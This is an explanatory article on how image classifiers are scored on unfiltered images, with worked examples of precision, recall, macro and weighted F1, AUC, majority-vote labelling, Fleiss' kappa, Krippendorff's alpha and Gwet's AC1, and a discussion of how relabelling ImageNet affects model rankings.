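# Evaluating image classifiers on unfiltered real-world images: majority-vote labels, annotator agreement and the choice of metric

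## How an image classifier is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns images to classes. The classes may be objects (dog, teapot), kinds of scene, or judgements such as "safe" and "unsafe". Social media companies use classifiers to find pornography and violence in the pictures their users upload, and social scientists use them to sort photograph collections too large to go through by hand. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled images. Some are vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and can sort images by whatever the instruction describes.

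To measure how often an image classifier is right, evaluators run it on images for which they already have the correct answers and count the matches. The score depends on the classifier, but also on which images the evaluators use, whose answers they count as correct, and which formula they use to summarize the comparison.

### Scores, thresholds and correct answers

A classifier's raw output is a score for each class, usually between 0 and 1. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns a score and a yes/no flag for each category of harm in an image, plus one overall flag. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. A low score can be misleading, because the model cannot check images for hate or harassment and returns 0 in those categories for any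 image without text, whatever the picture shows.

A vision-language model produces words, so its developers need an extra step to get a score out of it. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, gave such a model an image, a written safety policy and the question whether the image violates the policy. The team then took the likelihood of the answer "Yes" and of the answer "No" and computed

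$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where LL is the logarithm of the likelihood and T and α are constants that the developers set. With T = 1 and α = 0 the score is simply the share of "Yes": if "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A larger α pulls every score towards one half.

To act on a classifier's score, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which an image counts as "unsafe". Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, advises against using 0.5 by default when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or one class is much rarer. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer unsafe images. A good threshold can stop being suitable when the model changes. OpenAI keeps upgrading its moderation model and tells developers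 that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

A test set is a collection of images that the developers kept out of training, each with a label that counts as correct. Evaluators call these labels the ground truth, though they are often the opinions of a few paid annotators. Where several people judge each image, the test usually uses the majority-vote label, the one that more than half of them chose, and a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa measures how much they agreed beyond chance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a test score is a fair estimate of future performance: the classifier has not been fitted to the test images, the images are a random sample from one source, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate holds only for further images from the same source.

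### One confusion matrix, worked through

In an example set of 100 images, 40 are unsafe and 60 are safe according to the ground truth. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 36 of the 100 as unsafe. A confusion matrix is a table that compares the classifier's answers with the ground truth.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 36 |
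| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (30 + 54)/100 = 0.84. It counts all 16 errors equally, although a false positive takes down a harmless picture and a false negative leaves a harmful one up. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025), in *MLMC*, make the same criticism with a medical example, where a false positive means diagnosing a healthy patient as sick and a false negative means missing a sick patient's illness.

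Precision and recall separate the two. Precision is the share of flagged images that were unsafe, 30/36 = 0.833. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flagged, 30/40 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two numbers. A useless classifier that flagged all 100 images would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4. The ordinary average of those is 0.70, while F1 is 0.57. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives a shortcut, in which F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged images plus the number of unsafe ones. For the classifier in the table, that gives 60/(36 + 40) = 0.789.

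The classifier left 64 images unflagged, including 54 of the 60 safe images, so the F1 for the safe class is (2 × 54)/(64 + 60) = 0.871. Macro F1 is the average of the per-class values, (0.789 + 0.871)/2 = 0.830. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set, which gives 0.4 × 0.789 + 0.6 × 0.871 = 0.838. It is usually close to accuracy, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. The weight of 0.4 is the prevalence of unsafe images, the share of the test set that belongs to the class the evaluators are looking for.

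If the evaluators lower the threshold to 0.3, the classifier catches 38 of the 40 unsafe images, eight more than before, and wrongly flags 16 of the 60 safe ones, ten more.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Precision, unsafe | 0.833 | 0.704 |
| Recall, unsafe | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| F1, unsafe | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| F1, safe | 0.871 | 0.830 |
| Macro F1 | 0.830 | 0.819 |
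| Weighted F1 | 0.838 | 0.822 |

Accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1 are better at the higher threshold, while F1 for the unsafe class is better at the lower one. If the two columns described competing products, the product that ranked first would depend on which metric the evaluators reported.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". The first averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The second averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the example, the second formula gives 0.832 at the higher threshold and 0.836 at the lower, so the lower threshold scores better, whereas the higher one does under the first formula. Opitz and Burst warn that the second formula gives overly high scores to classifiers that lean heavily towards one class, and the two formulas can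 differ by as much as 0.5. They recommend the first.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The example has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs, and if the unsafe image scores higher in 2,160 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5. Both columns of the table come from one classifier and so share one AUC. A single figure for the classifier is convenient, but whoever deploys it must still choose a threshold. AUC also requires scores, which some classifiers don't return. When Meta's researchers tested *Llama Guard* (2023), a safety classifier for text, they could not compute average precision, another threshold-free measure, for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service because neither returned a probability. They used precision,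 recall and F1 for that comparison instead.

The unsafe/safe example is binary, with one yes/no question per image. In multiclass scoring, each image has exactly one correct class out of several, such as dog, cat or horse. In multi-label scoring, several labels may be correct at once, as when a picture shows both violence and self-harm. The usual way to extend F1 to either case is to treat each class as its own yes/no question and average the results. *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes this method. Accuracy is harsh in the multi-label case because the library counts an image as correct only if every label matches. A classifier that finds two of three labels gets no credit for that image.

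### Curated benchmarks and unfiltered images

A benchmark is a test set that many researchers share to compare their classifiers. Most benchmarks are curated, meaning that someone selected, cleaned or constructed the images. ImageNet, the best known, covers 1,000 object classes. Its makers collected candidates from web searches, had at least ten paid workers look at each one, and threw out images on which the workers disagreed. Its validation set holds 50 images of every class. Unfiltered images are taken as they appear on a website or platform. They include odd crops, screenshots and text over the picture, and some subjects appear thousands of times as often as others.

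Shirali and Hardt (2023) studied the effect of curation in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* by rebuilding ImageNet from LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned images crawled from the web. They picked images by caption alone and got 822,000 images in 915 of the ImageNet classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new set when every class counted equally. Weighting classes by how common they are on the web lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

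Shirali and Hardt found little sign that the new images are harder. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, did about equally well on both sets, to within 2%. They concede that CLIP may have had an advantage, since they used its text side to select the images. Images within a class varied more in the new set, and the ImageNet models did badly in the classes where variety had grown most. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference in variety to the human filtering of ImageNet. A worker who sees the picture can reject an untypical teapot, whereas a search through captions checks only the text. Their collection is still much tidier than a social media feed, because they removed images with more than one label and images tagged as not safe for work.

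### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or test a classifier and the images it is now applied to. The three main kinds lower scores in different ways.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when images look different from the training images but their labels keep their meaning. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which the photographs did little to prepare it for.

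The proportion of each class can change while the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose the classifier from the worked example moves to a platform where 100 in 10,000 images are unsafe, and it still catches 75% of the unsafe images and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It then makes 75 correct flags and 990 false ones, so precision drops from 0.83 to 0.07 and F1 for the unsafe class from 0.79 to 0.13, while accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.90. The textbook name for this is label shift, although no image changes its label. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the clearer term "prior probability shift".

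Finally, the label's meaning may change while the images stay the same, which the textbook calls concept shift. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Google's policy for ShieldGemma 2 covers only violence that is shocking, sensational or gratuitous. Flagging a restrained battle scene could therefore be correct under OpenAI's definition and a false alarm under Google's. The ShieldGemma Team relabelled images from UnsafeBench, a public dataset of about 10,000 images, under its own policies, and many that had counted as unsafe became safe. So few unsafe images remained for violence and dangerous content that, for those categories, the team reported the share of safe images each classifier did not flag instead of F1.

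Results from such tests are hard to compare. The ShieldGemma Team reported an F1 of 64.2% for its model on the sexual category of UnsafeBench. *KidsNanny* (2026) reported 76.68% for the same model on 1,054 images from that category, and suggested that the threshold, the prompt wording or the make-up of the test set might explain the gap. The labels seem at least as likely a cause, because the ShieldGemma Team had rewritten the labels it used.

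### Whether the order of classifiers survives

Someone who only wants to pick the best classifier needs to know whether new labels, a new metric or new images change the order of the candidates. If such a change takes ten points off every candidate's score, the choice stays the same.

ImageNet is the main evidence that the order tends to hold. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a fresh test set by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did some 11% to 14% worse on it, yet their ranking stayed largely intact. The explanation that Recht and colleagues offer is a small piece of mathematics. Give each model j a single number for its skill, s, and each image a number for its difficulty, and let the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a right answer depends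 on skill minus difficulty, the model's accuracy works out as

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability and always rises with it. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every accuracy, but a model with more skill stays ahead.

In other comparisons, the ranking changed with the metric or the test images. Opitz rescored the entries to a 2017 contest in sorting tweets by sentiment, a text task that uses the same metrics. Two systems tied for first on the official metric, average recall over the three classes, with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system, with 66.9%, had the highest accuracy of the top eight. The ShieldGemma Team compared four models on sexual content, using artificial images it had generated and the relabelled UnsafeBench images. ShieldGemma 2 came first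 and LlavaGuard, an earlier safety classifier, came last on both sets. Gemma 3, the general model from which Google made ShieldGemma 2, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by 82.5% to 80.3% on the artificial images but lost to it by 50.4% to 57.1% on UnsafeBench. The team had tuned the threshold for Gemma 3 but not for GPT-4o mini, which may explain some of Gemma 3's lead on the artificial images.

The formula from Recht and colleagues assumes that one number describes a model's skill on every image, so we should expect it to be less reliable where that assumption fails. The assumption is plausible for models trained on ImageNet and tested on ordinary photographs of objects. It is much less plausible when one classifier is good at photographs and another at pictures with text on them, or when one tends to agree with the people who supplied the old labels and another with those who supplied the new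 ones.

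## Majority votes and Fleiss' kappa, worked by hand

A majority vote may involve as few as three people. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) asked three crowd workers whether each picture from the web showed the thing its caption mentioned, such as a house or a flag, and kept the majority answer as the label. On average, two workers gave the same answer 83.6% of the time. The accuracy of these labels depends on how often each worker is right and on whether workers make mistakes on the same images.

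### How much a vote helps

Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question about an image. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three annotators label an image independently and each is right with probability p = 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.896, so the vote removes about half of the errors. At p = 0.6 the gain is small (0.648), and at p = 0.5 there is none. Below 0.5 the majority is less accurate than a single annotator. At p = 0.4, for example, it is right only 35% of the time.

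In *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021) ran seven experiments in which crowd workers looked for a target shape in a cluttered artificial picture. Average individual accuracy ranged from 53% to 80% across the experiments. At 53%, a majority vote of three would be right only 54.5% of the time. The team also discarded the answers of 45 of its 251 participants as insincere.

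We can also estimate each annotator's accuracy, p, from the agreement rate. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the 83.6% agreement in Basu and colleagues' data would mean p² + (1 − p)² = 0.836. That gives p ≈ 0.91 and a majority that is right about 98% of the time. But this holds only if the annotators' mistakes are independent, which we can't determine from the agreement rate.

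### Shared mistakes, ambiguous images and ties

Some images mislead most people in the same way, such as a film still that looks like a news photograph. Suppose one image in five is like this, and annotators get only 40% of those right but 90% of the rest. Individual accuracy is still 0.8 on average, but the majority of three is now right on 35.2% of the misleading images and 97.2% of the others, or 84.8% overall instead of 89.6%. The majority of a hundred or so annotators would be wrong on nearly all the misleading images and right on nearly all the others, so overall accuracy would fall to about 80%, the same as one annotator's. Yasmin, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Crowdsourcing-Based Image Classification Through Expanded Input Elicitation and Machine Learning*, note that majority voting does well on simple tasks and tends to do worse on those that need expertise.

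Other images have no clear answer. If 60% of people would call a picture unsafe, a panel of three will still label it "safe" about 35% of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. This is common for questions of judgement. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) found low agreement on which values, such as humility, a social media post expresses, and they warn against majority labels for that task.

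With more than two classes, an image may have no majority label. Suppose three annotators independently sort images into three classes, and each is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks either wrong class equally often. All three choose different classes with probability 6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.048, or about one image in twenty. If they are right only 60% of the time, it is about one in seven. When there is no majority, evaluators have to drop the image, pick a label at random or ask another annotator.

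### Alternatives to a simple majority of three

The most obvious remedy is to add voters. If annotators are independent and each is correct with probability p = 0.8, the majority vote is correct with probability 0.942 for five voters and 0.967 for seven, but seven voters cost more than double the original amount.

Evaluators can also send the split images to an expert. At p = 0.8, three annotators split on 48% of images, and an infallible expert who labelled all of these would raise accuracy from 0.896 to 0.992. The remaining errors are images that all three annotators got wrong, which the expert never sees because the annotators agreed. There are more of these errors when annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

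A cheaper way to get clean labels is to keep only the unanimous images, much as ImageNet's makers discarded images on which their workers disagreed. In the same example, this leaves 52% of the images, and 98.5% of their labels are right. But the discarded images include most of the hard cases, so the test is easier than classifying the unfiltered images the classifier will be used on.

Evaluators can also give better annotators more weight. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. The first votes "unsafe" and the other two vote "safe". If both classes are equally likely beforehand, the odds for "unsafe" are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and those for "safe" are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the image is unsafe with probability 19/21.25, or 89%. A plain majority vote would label it safe. Majority votes by these three are right 81.6% of the time, compared with 95% for the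 best annotator alone.

This requires knowing who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published the standard solution in 1979, and *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) describes it. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, re-estimates the labels from those matrices, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. It assumes that annotators err independently, so if most of them share a mistake, it will rate the one person who labels correctly as unreliable. The gain can also be tiny. When Jung and Lease used the method to combine the outputs of ten classifiers on a text task, it got 69.2% of the labels right, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote.

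Votes can also be weighted by the annotators' own confidence. In the confidence-weighted vote that Yasmin and colleagues tested, one "unsafe" vote with 95% confidence beats two "safe" votes with 40% confidence each. The method depends on people knowing when they are right, and often they don't. "Surprisingly popular" voting is meant for questions on which the majority is systematically wrong. Annotators give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and the option chosen more often than predicted wins. If 40% say "unsafe" when the annotators expected only 20% to, the label is "unsafe".

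### Fleiss' kappa, step by step

Evaluators usually report how far the annotators agreed, whatever the voting rule. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people who answer at random also agree some of the time, so kappa statistics correct for chance agreement. The original kappa was for one fixed pair of raters. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended it to any fixed number of raters per item, who need not be the same people each time. This suits crowd work, where each image goes to whoever is available.

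Here are two sets of ten images, each judged by three annotators.

| Votes on the image | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unsafe | 3 images | 0 images |
| 2 unsafe, 1 safe | 2 images | 0 images |
| 1 unsafe, 2 safe | 1 image | 3 images |
| 3 safe | 4 images | 7 images |

**Agreement on one image.** Let n be the number of annotators and x the number who chose class c for image i. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains the agreement on an image as the share of all pairs of annotators in which both gave the same answer.

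$$P_i = \sum_c \frac{x_{ic}(x_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Three annotators form three pairs. If they are unanimous, all three pairs agree and P = 1. If they split two to one, only one pair agrees and P = 1/3.

The mean agreement P̄ is the per-image agreement averaged over the N images. Both sets have seven unanimous images, which score 1, and three split ones, which score 1/3, so P̄ = (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3)/10 = 0.8 for both.

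**Chance agreement.** Pool all the votes and find the share p of votes that went to each class. If two annotators voted at random with those shares, they would agree with probability

$$P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

In the balanced set, 14 of the 30 votes are for "unsafe" and 16 for "safe", so chance agreement is (14/30)² + (16/30)² = 0.502. In the mostly safe set, 3 votes are for "unsafe" and 27 for "safe", so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

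**The ratio.** Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that there could have been above chance.

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For the balanced set, κ = (0.8 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502) = 0.60. For the mostly safe set, κ = (0.8 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11. Observed agreement is 0.8 in both sets, but kappa looks respectable for the balanced set and is negative for the mostly safe set, meaning the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

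Fleiss' kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. Its minimum is −1/(n − 1) for n annotators, which is −0.5 for three. A high value does not mean that the labels are correct, as *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) stresses for the two-person version. Annotators can agree perfectly because they all make the same mistake.

### Why rare classes lower kappa

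Ten images are too few to prove much, but the effect is general. If annotators are right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe images, and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of images. This figure stays the same as we vary the proportion of unsafe images.

| Share of images that are unsafe | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Majority "unsafe" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
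| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 26% |

Kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07 even though the annotators are equally good in every row. Unsafe images are often rare in unfiltered data, so a low kappa there may not mean the annotators were careless. For the same reason, raw agreement doesn't determine kappa. The 83.6% agreement in Basu and colleagues' data would give a kappa of 0.67 if half the answers were "yes" and 0.09 if nine in ten were.

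Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. According to Moons and Vandervieren, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects to the way kappa's chance term is calculated, since it uses every vote as if the annotators had cast all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that reliable measurement really is difficult in a population where nearly everyone is alike. The last column of the table is some support for Kraemer. When one image in a hundred is unsafe, false alarms outnumber correct flags, just as they did when the example classifier moved to a platform with few unsafe images, and three quarters of the images with the label "unsafe" are in fact safe. A test set with such labels would give poor estimates of precision and recall for the unsafe class, and a low kappa is a fair warning of that. (Real annotators seldom mistake a landscape for pornography, so the actual damage should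 be smaller than in the table.)

One remedy is to require more than a simple majority for the rare class. If an image is labelled unsafe only when all three annotators say so, 88% of the unsafe labels in the bottom row are correct, but the rule misses 27% of the unsafe images.

It also helps to report agreement for each class separately. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) recommend this for rare conditions in their paper *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. For two annotators, agreement on a class equals the F1 score of one against the other. In the balanced set, agreement is 0.79 on "unsafe" and 0.81 on "safe". In the mostly safe set, it is 0 on "unsafe" and 0.89 on "safe". Each of the three unsafe votes in that set fell on a different image, so the set contains no evidence that the annotators could recognize an unsafe image.

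### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Many authors describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Moons and Vandervieren count more than 92,000 citations of the scale.

The cut-offs have no theory or data behind them. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the scale was arbitrary and offered it as a useful guideline, as Honda and Ohyama (2020) note in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Moons and Vandervieren add that Landis and Koch based it on their own experience with kappa for two raters and two classes, and that later authors apply it to every agreement statistic, whatever the number of raters, classes or items. Vanbelle and colleagues object that the right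 standard depends on the use. Agreement of 0.70 may be enough for measuring the heart rate of recreational runners, but would probably be too low in medicine.

The scale also ignores sampling error, which is large in small studies. The balanced set, at 0.598, counts as "moderate". If one annotator had changed one vote, turning a two-to-one "unsafe" into a unanimous one, kappa would be 0.73 and the agreement "substantial". *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) gives a formula for the standard error. For the balanced set it yields 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 up to the maximum of 1 and covers five of the scale's six labels. In a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart traces, and kappa was 0.44, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.67. Leaving out one obstetrician, who had called traces abnormal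 nearly twice as often as the others, raised kappa to 0.74.

Gwet also warns that some common software uses an older standard error, which is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement. In his simulations, 95% confidence intervals built from it contained the true kappa 56% to 60% of the time, while those from his formula did so 93% to 95% of the time. For anyone who still wants a verbal label, he proposes the highest band that kappa reaches with a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, agreement on the balanced set would be "fair".

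### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Two other statistics keep the form of kappa and change the chance term. The first, Krippendorff's alpha, makes a small correction by never comparing a vote with itself. Fleiss' chance term allows this because it is the probability that two votes drawn from the pool match when the first is put back before the second is drawn. In the mostly safe set, chance agreement becomes (27 × 26 + 3 × 2)/(30 × 29) = 0.814 instead of 0.82, and alpha is −0.07 where kappa was −0.11. With a thousand images, the difference would be negligible.

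The main reason to use alpha is that it handles both ordered categories, such as "mild, moderate, severe", and images with different numbers of votes. It doesn't solve the problem with rare classes, because it otherwise defines chance agreement the same way as Fleiss' kappa.

AC1, which Gwet introduced in 2008, defines chance agreement differently from kappa. Honda and Ohyama explain the reasoning for two classes. Two annotators can agree by luck only if at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the votes as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for "unsafe". This treats evenly divided votes as a sign of much guessing and one-sided votes as a sign of little. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, 2p(1 − p). For the mostly safe set it is 0.18,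 so AC1 = (0.8 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The case for AC1 is that it stays close to what people see in the data. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) gives an example where two raters agree on most cases but kappa is negative, while AC1 is very near the raw agreement. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), the trouble with kappa became visible once prevalence passed 60%, and AC1 was hardly affected.

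Vanbelle and colleagues cite the criticism that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which makes the result hard to interpret. In the mostly safe set, the 0.18 that AC1 subtracts is exactly the chance of disagreement under Fleiss' definition. AC1 can also be reassuring when it shouldn't be. For the annotators in the prevalence table, it rises from 0.64 to 0.74 to 0.78 as unsafe images become rarer, while the share of correct "unsafe" labels falls from 97% to 26%. In the mostly safe set it is 0.76, although no two annotators labelled the same image unsafe.

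The verbal scale for kappa also can't be applied to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), two clinicians' diagnoses of one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) calls the Landis and Koch labels inappropriate for AC1. For a test set with a rare class, the most informative report is probably kappa or alpha with an interval, along with the prevalence and the agreement on each class.

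### Classifier scores and annotator consensus

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on how much the annotators agreed. The clearest figures come from text classification. In *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Allen, Polat and Groth (2024) used GPT-4 to classify whether a sentence written by a language model contained a hallucination, meaning content that the model's input does not support. Crowd workers labelled the 499 test items with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373, and the classifier matched the majority label on 81.4% of the items.

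| Human votes | Items | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 145 | 0.621 |
| 4 to 1 | 171 | 0.854 |
| Unanimous | 183 | 0.929 |

Part of the reason must be that items that divide people are also hard for classifiers. But the labels are also less reliable on those items. With five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, a three-to-two majority is right only 80% of the time, a four-to-one majority 98.5%, and a unanimous one 99.9%. Even a perfect classifier would score about 80% on the most divided items. Allen and colleagues can't separate the two causes because they have no better labels to compare with. Either way, an evaluator who kept only the unanimous items would have reported 93% instead of 81% for the same classifier.

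Label errors affect the ranking of classifiers less than their scores, provided the label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors. Suppose 1,000 images have majority labels from three annotators at p = 0.8, and 104 of those labels are wrong. Classifier A is correct on 950 images and classifier B on 900, and both make their mistakes independently of the annotators. A will match about 856 labels and B about 817. The gap narrows from 50 images to 40, but A still ranks higher.

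Suppose classifier B is also right on 900 images, but all 100 of its mistakes are on images that the annotators got wrong too. B matches the 896 correct labels and 100 of the wrong ones, so it scores 99.6% and beats A by a wide margin. This case is extreme, but a milder version can occur whenever a classifier was trained on labels from the same kind of people who label the test images.

### Whether consensus labels give the same ranking as expert labels

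Jung and Lease tested this directly, again on text. Ten teams in a 2011 contest had submitted classifiers that decided whether a document was relevant to a search query. Jung and Lease ranked the classifiers by majority-vote crowd labels and compared that ranking with one based on 1,000 expert judgements. They did this for four metrics, including specificity, the share of irrelevant documents that a classifier correctly rejects. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

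| Metric | Rank correlation with the expert ranking | Pairs of classifiers in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 2.2% |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 13.3% |
| Recall | 0.77 | 6.7% |
| Specificity | 0.46 | 20.0% |

The crowd labels ranked the classifiers nearly as well as the expert labels did by precision, but poorly by specificity, reversing about nine of the 45 pairs. The scores matched better than the ranks, with correlations of 0.90 or more for every metric except specificity. One very bad classifier probably accounts for some of this agreement. Its accuracy on the expert labels was 0.37, while the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.70, and any reasonable set of labels would put it last.

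The order of the top classifiers was harder to determine, because five had accuracies between 0.68 and 0.70 on the expert labels and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Jung and Lease treated such cases as ties. A leaderboard that does not may show changes of rank that are only noise.

Jung and Lease cite more encouraging research by Ellen Voorhees from about a decade earlier. It found that evaluations of search systems remained reliable even though assessors differed considerably over which documents were relevant.

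Jung and Lease's results may overstate how well crowd labels rank classifiers. The contest asked teams to classify documents by combining crowd judgements, so the ten classifiers may well have shared mistakes with the crowd labels used to score them, as classifier B does with its annotators. When classifiers and annotators share fewer mistakes, the ranking from crowd labels could agree less with the expert ranking.

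## ImageNet relabelled: the same models under two sets of labels

Since 2020, several research groups have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If evaluators score the same classifiers on these images against both the old and new labels, any change in the ranking comes from the labels and the rule for matching predictions to them. ImageNet is therefore a good place to check whether mistakes that classifiers share with annotators change how the classifiers rank. Such shared mistakes may have made the crowd labels in Jung and Lease's data look better than they were.

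### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers took their class names from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. They searched the web for each name and used it as the proposed label for every picture the search returned. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), paid workers then saw a grid of pictures from one search, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every picture that contained the object. The workers only confirmed or rejected the proposed label, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were.

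People often confirm a label when it is shown on its own. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the task on 10,000 validation images, also asking workers about labels suggested by ten classifiers. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the official one. The official labels of those images in effect came from the search engine.

### Faults in the labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the newest relabelling, covers the whole validation set. It reports that a third of the images contain objects from more than one class and that about 12% have a wrong label, including 3.8% that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

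When an image contains several objects, the official ImageNet label doesn't always name the main one. Tsipras and colleagues studied 2,156 such images, and on 650 of them most annotators chose a main object other than the one the label named.

Some classes overlap too much for anyone to separate them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but both classes are full of sunglasses. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small South American wild cats and tigers, although tigers have their own class.

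Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet's classes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts check all 13,450 validation images of these animals. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

### ReaL, the 2020 labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, made the best-known early set of new labels, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"). They had six classifiers propose labels, about seven per image, and kept the original label unchecked wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. Five raters judged each proposal for the remaining 24,889 images. The team combined these judgements with the Dawid–Skene method, which came closer than a majority vote to the labels of five computer vision experts. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater. They discarded the 3,163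 images left with no label and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of an image's remaining labels.

Progress looked slower on the new labels. Among the weaker half of the classifiers, one extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL, and among the stronger half to only 0.51. The two best single classifiers were 0.83 points apart on the original labels and 0.01 apart on ReaL. The ranking barely changed, though, with only two neighbouring pairs among the 29 single classifiers compared swapping places.

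That is only partly reassuring, because all 29 models learned the classes from ImageNet's own training labels and so had similar opportunities to pick up their mistakes. Relabelling is a harder test of the ranking if some of the models learned from other sources.

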